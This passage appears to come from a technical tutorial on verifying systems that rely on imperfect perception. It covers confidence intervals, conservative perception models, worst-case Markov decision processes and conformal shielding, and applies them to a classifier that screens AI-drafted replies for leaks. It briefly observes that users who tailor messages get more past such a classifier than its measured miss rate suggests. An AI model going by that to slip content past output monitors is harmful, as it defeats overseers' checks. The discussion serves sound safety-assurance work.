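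A test set can miss rare mistakes. TaxiNet never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, but that is consistent with an error rate of about one in 700. Păsăreanu and her co-authors computed confidence intervals for their results, but left out the steps they had never observed. The intervals also took so long to compute that the team couldn't get beyond four steps within two hours.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, tested whether such ranges make a difference, using a simulated car that must brake for an obstacle. They proceeded in three steps:

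1. They divided the distance to the obstacle into short sections and counted how often the car's vision network detected the obstacle in each one.
2. They replaced each detection rate with a confidence interval, wide enough that all the intervals were likely to be right at once.
3. They widened the intervals further, because the detection rate also changes within a section.

PRISM then computed a range for the probability that the car stops in time. In 500 simulated drives the car crashed 330 times, which gives a good estimate of the true probability. The team's range contained that estimate however they divided the distance, while the ranges from models with a single detection rate for each section never did. However, the safe ranges can be very wide, and the proof that they are safe assumes that the third step widened the intervals enough.

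A Markov decision process can also leave some choices without probabilities. The checker considers every way of making those choices and reports the worst result. In the example with two languages, the engineer could leave the language open instead of assuming that 90 percent of drafts are in English. A single check then misses 55 percent in the worst case, and the loop with three drafts leaks 91 percent. The engineer can treat an unknown dependence between two checks the same way. After the first check misses a draft, the second may miss it with any probability from 0 to 1, and the worst result is the 5 percent from before.

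Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, change the system as well as the model. They use conformal prediction, which makes a classifier return a set of possible labels instead of one. The designers choose how often the set must contain the right label, for example 95 percent of the time, and use separate labelled examples to determine how large the sets must be. In their simulated version of the taxiing task, a robot may make a move only if it is acceptable for every position in the set. An output check could similarly block any draft whose set includes "unacceptable".

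This made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway, but it sometimes got stuck because no move was acceptable for all the positions. At 95 percent, the robot completed its task more often than without the method. At higher settings, the sets grew and the robot got stuck so often that it completed the task less often. The 95 percent figure is also an average over all inputs, so the sets could be right nearly always in English and much less often in another language. The figure holds only if new inputs resemble the labelled examples, an assumption that failed for TaxiNet in the dark.

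A confidence interval accounts for the limited number of messages tested, but not for differences between those messages and the ones the classifier receives in use. Testing a classifier on 1,000 English drafts gives a narrow interval for its error rate, but that interval doesn't apply to drafts in Portuguese. A worst-case model covers only the kinds of message that someone has listed and measured. Users who adapt their messages to a classifier generally get more of them past it than its measured miss rate suggests.

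If a team can't justify any limit on the classifier's miss rate, it has to leave the verdict unconstrained in the model. For an unacceptable draft, the worst-case probability of a leak is then 1 if any path through the control logic delivers a reply after an *allow*, and 0 if none does. Ordinary model checking with unconstrained verdicts gives the same answer.
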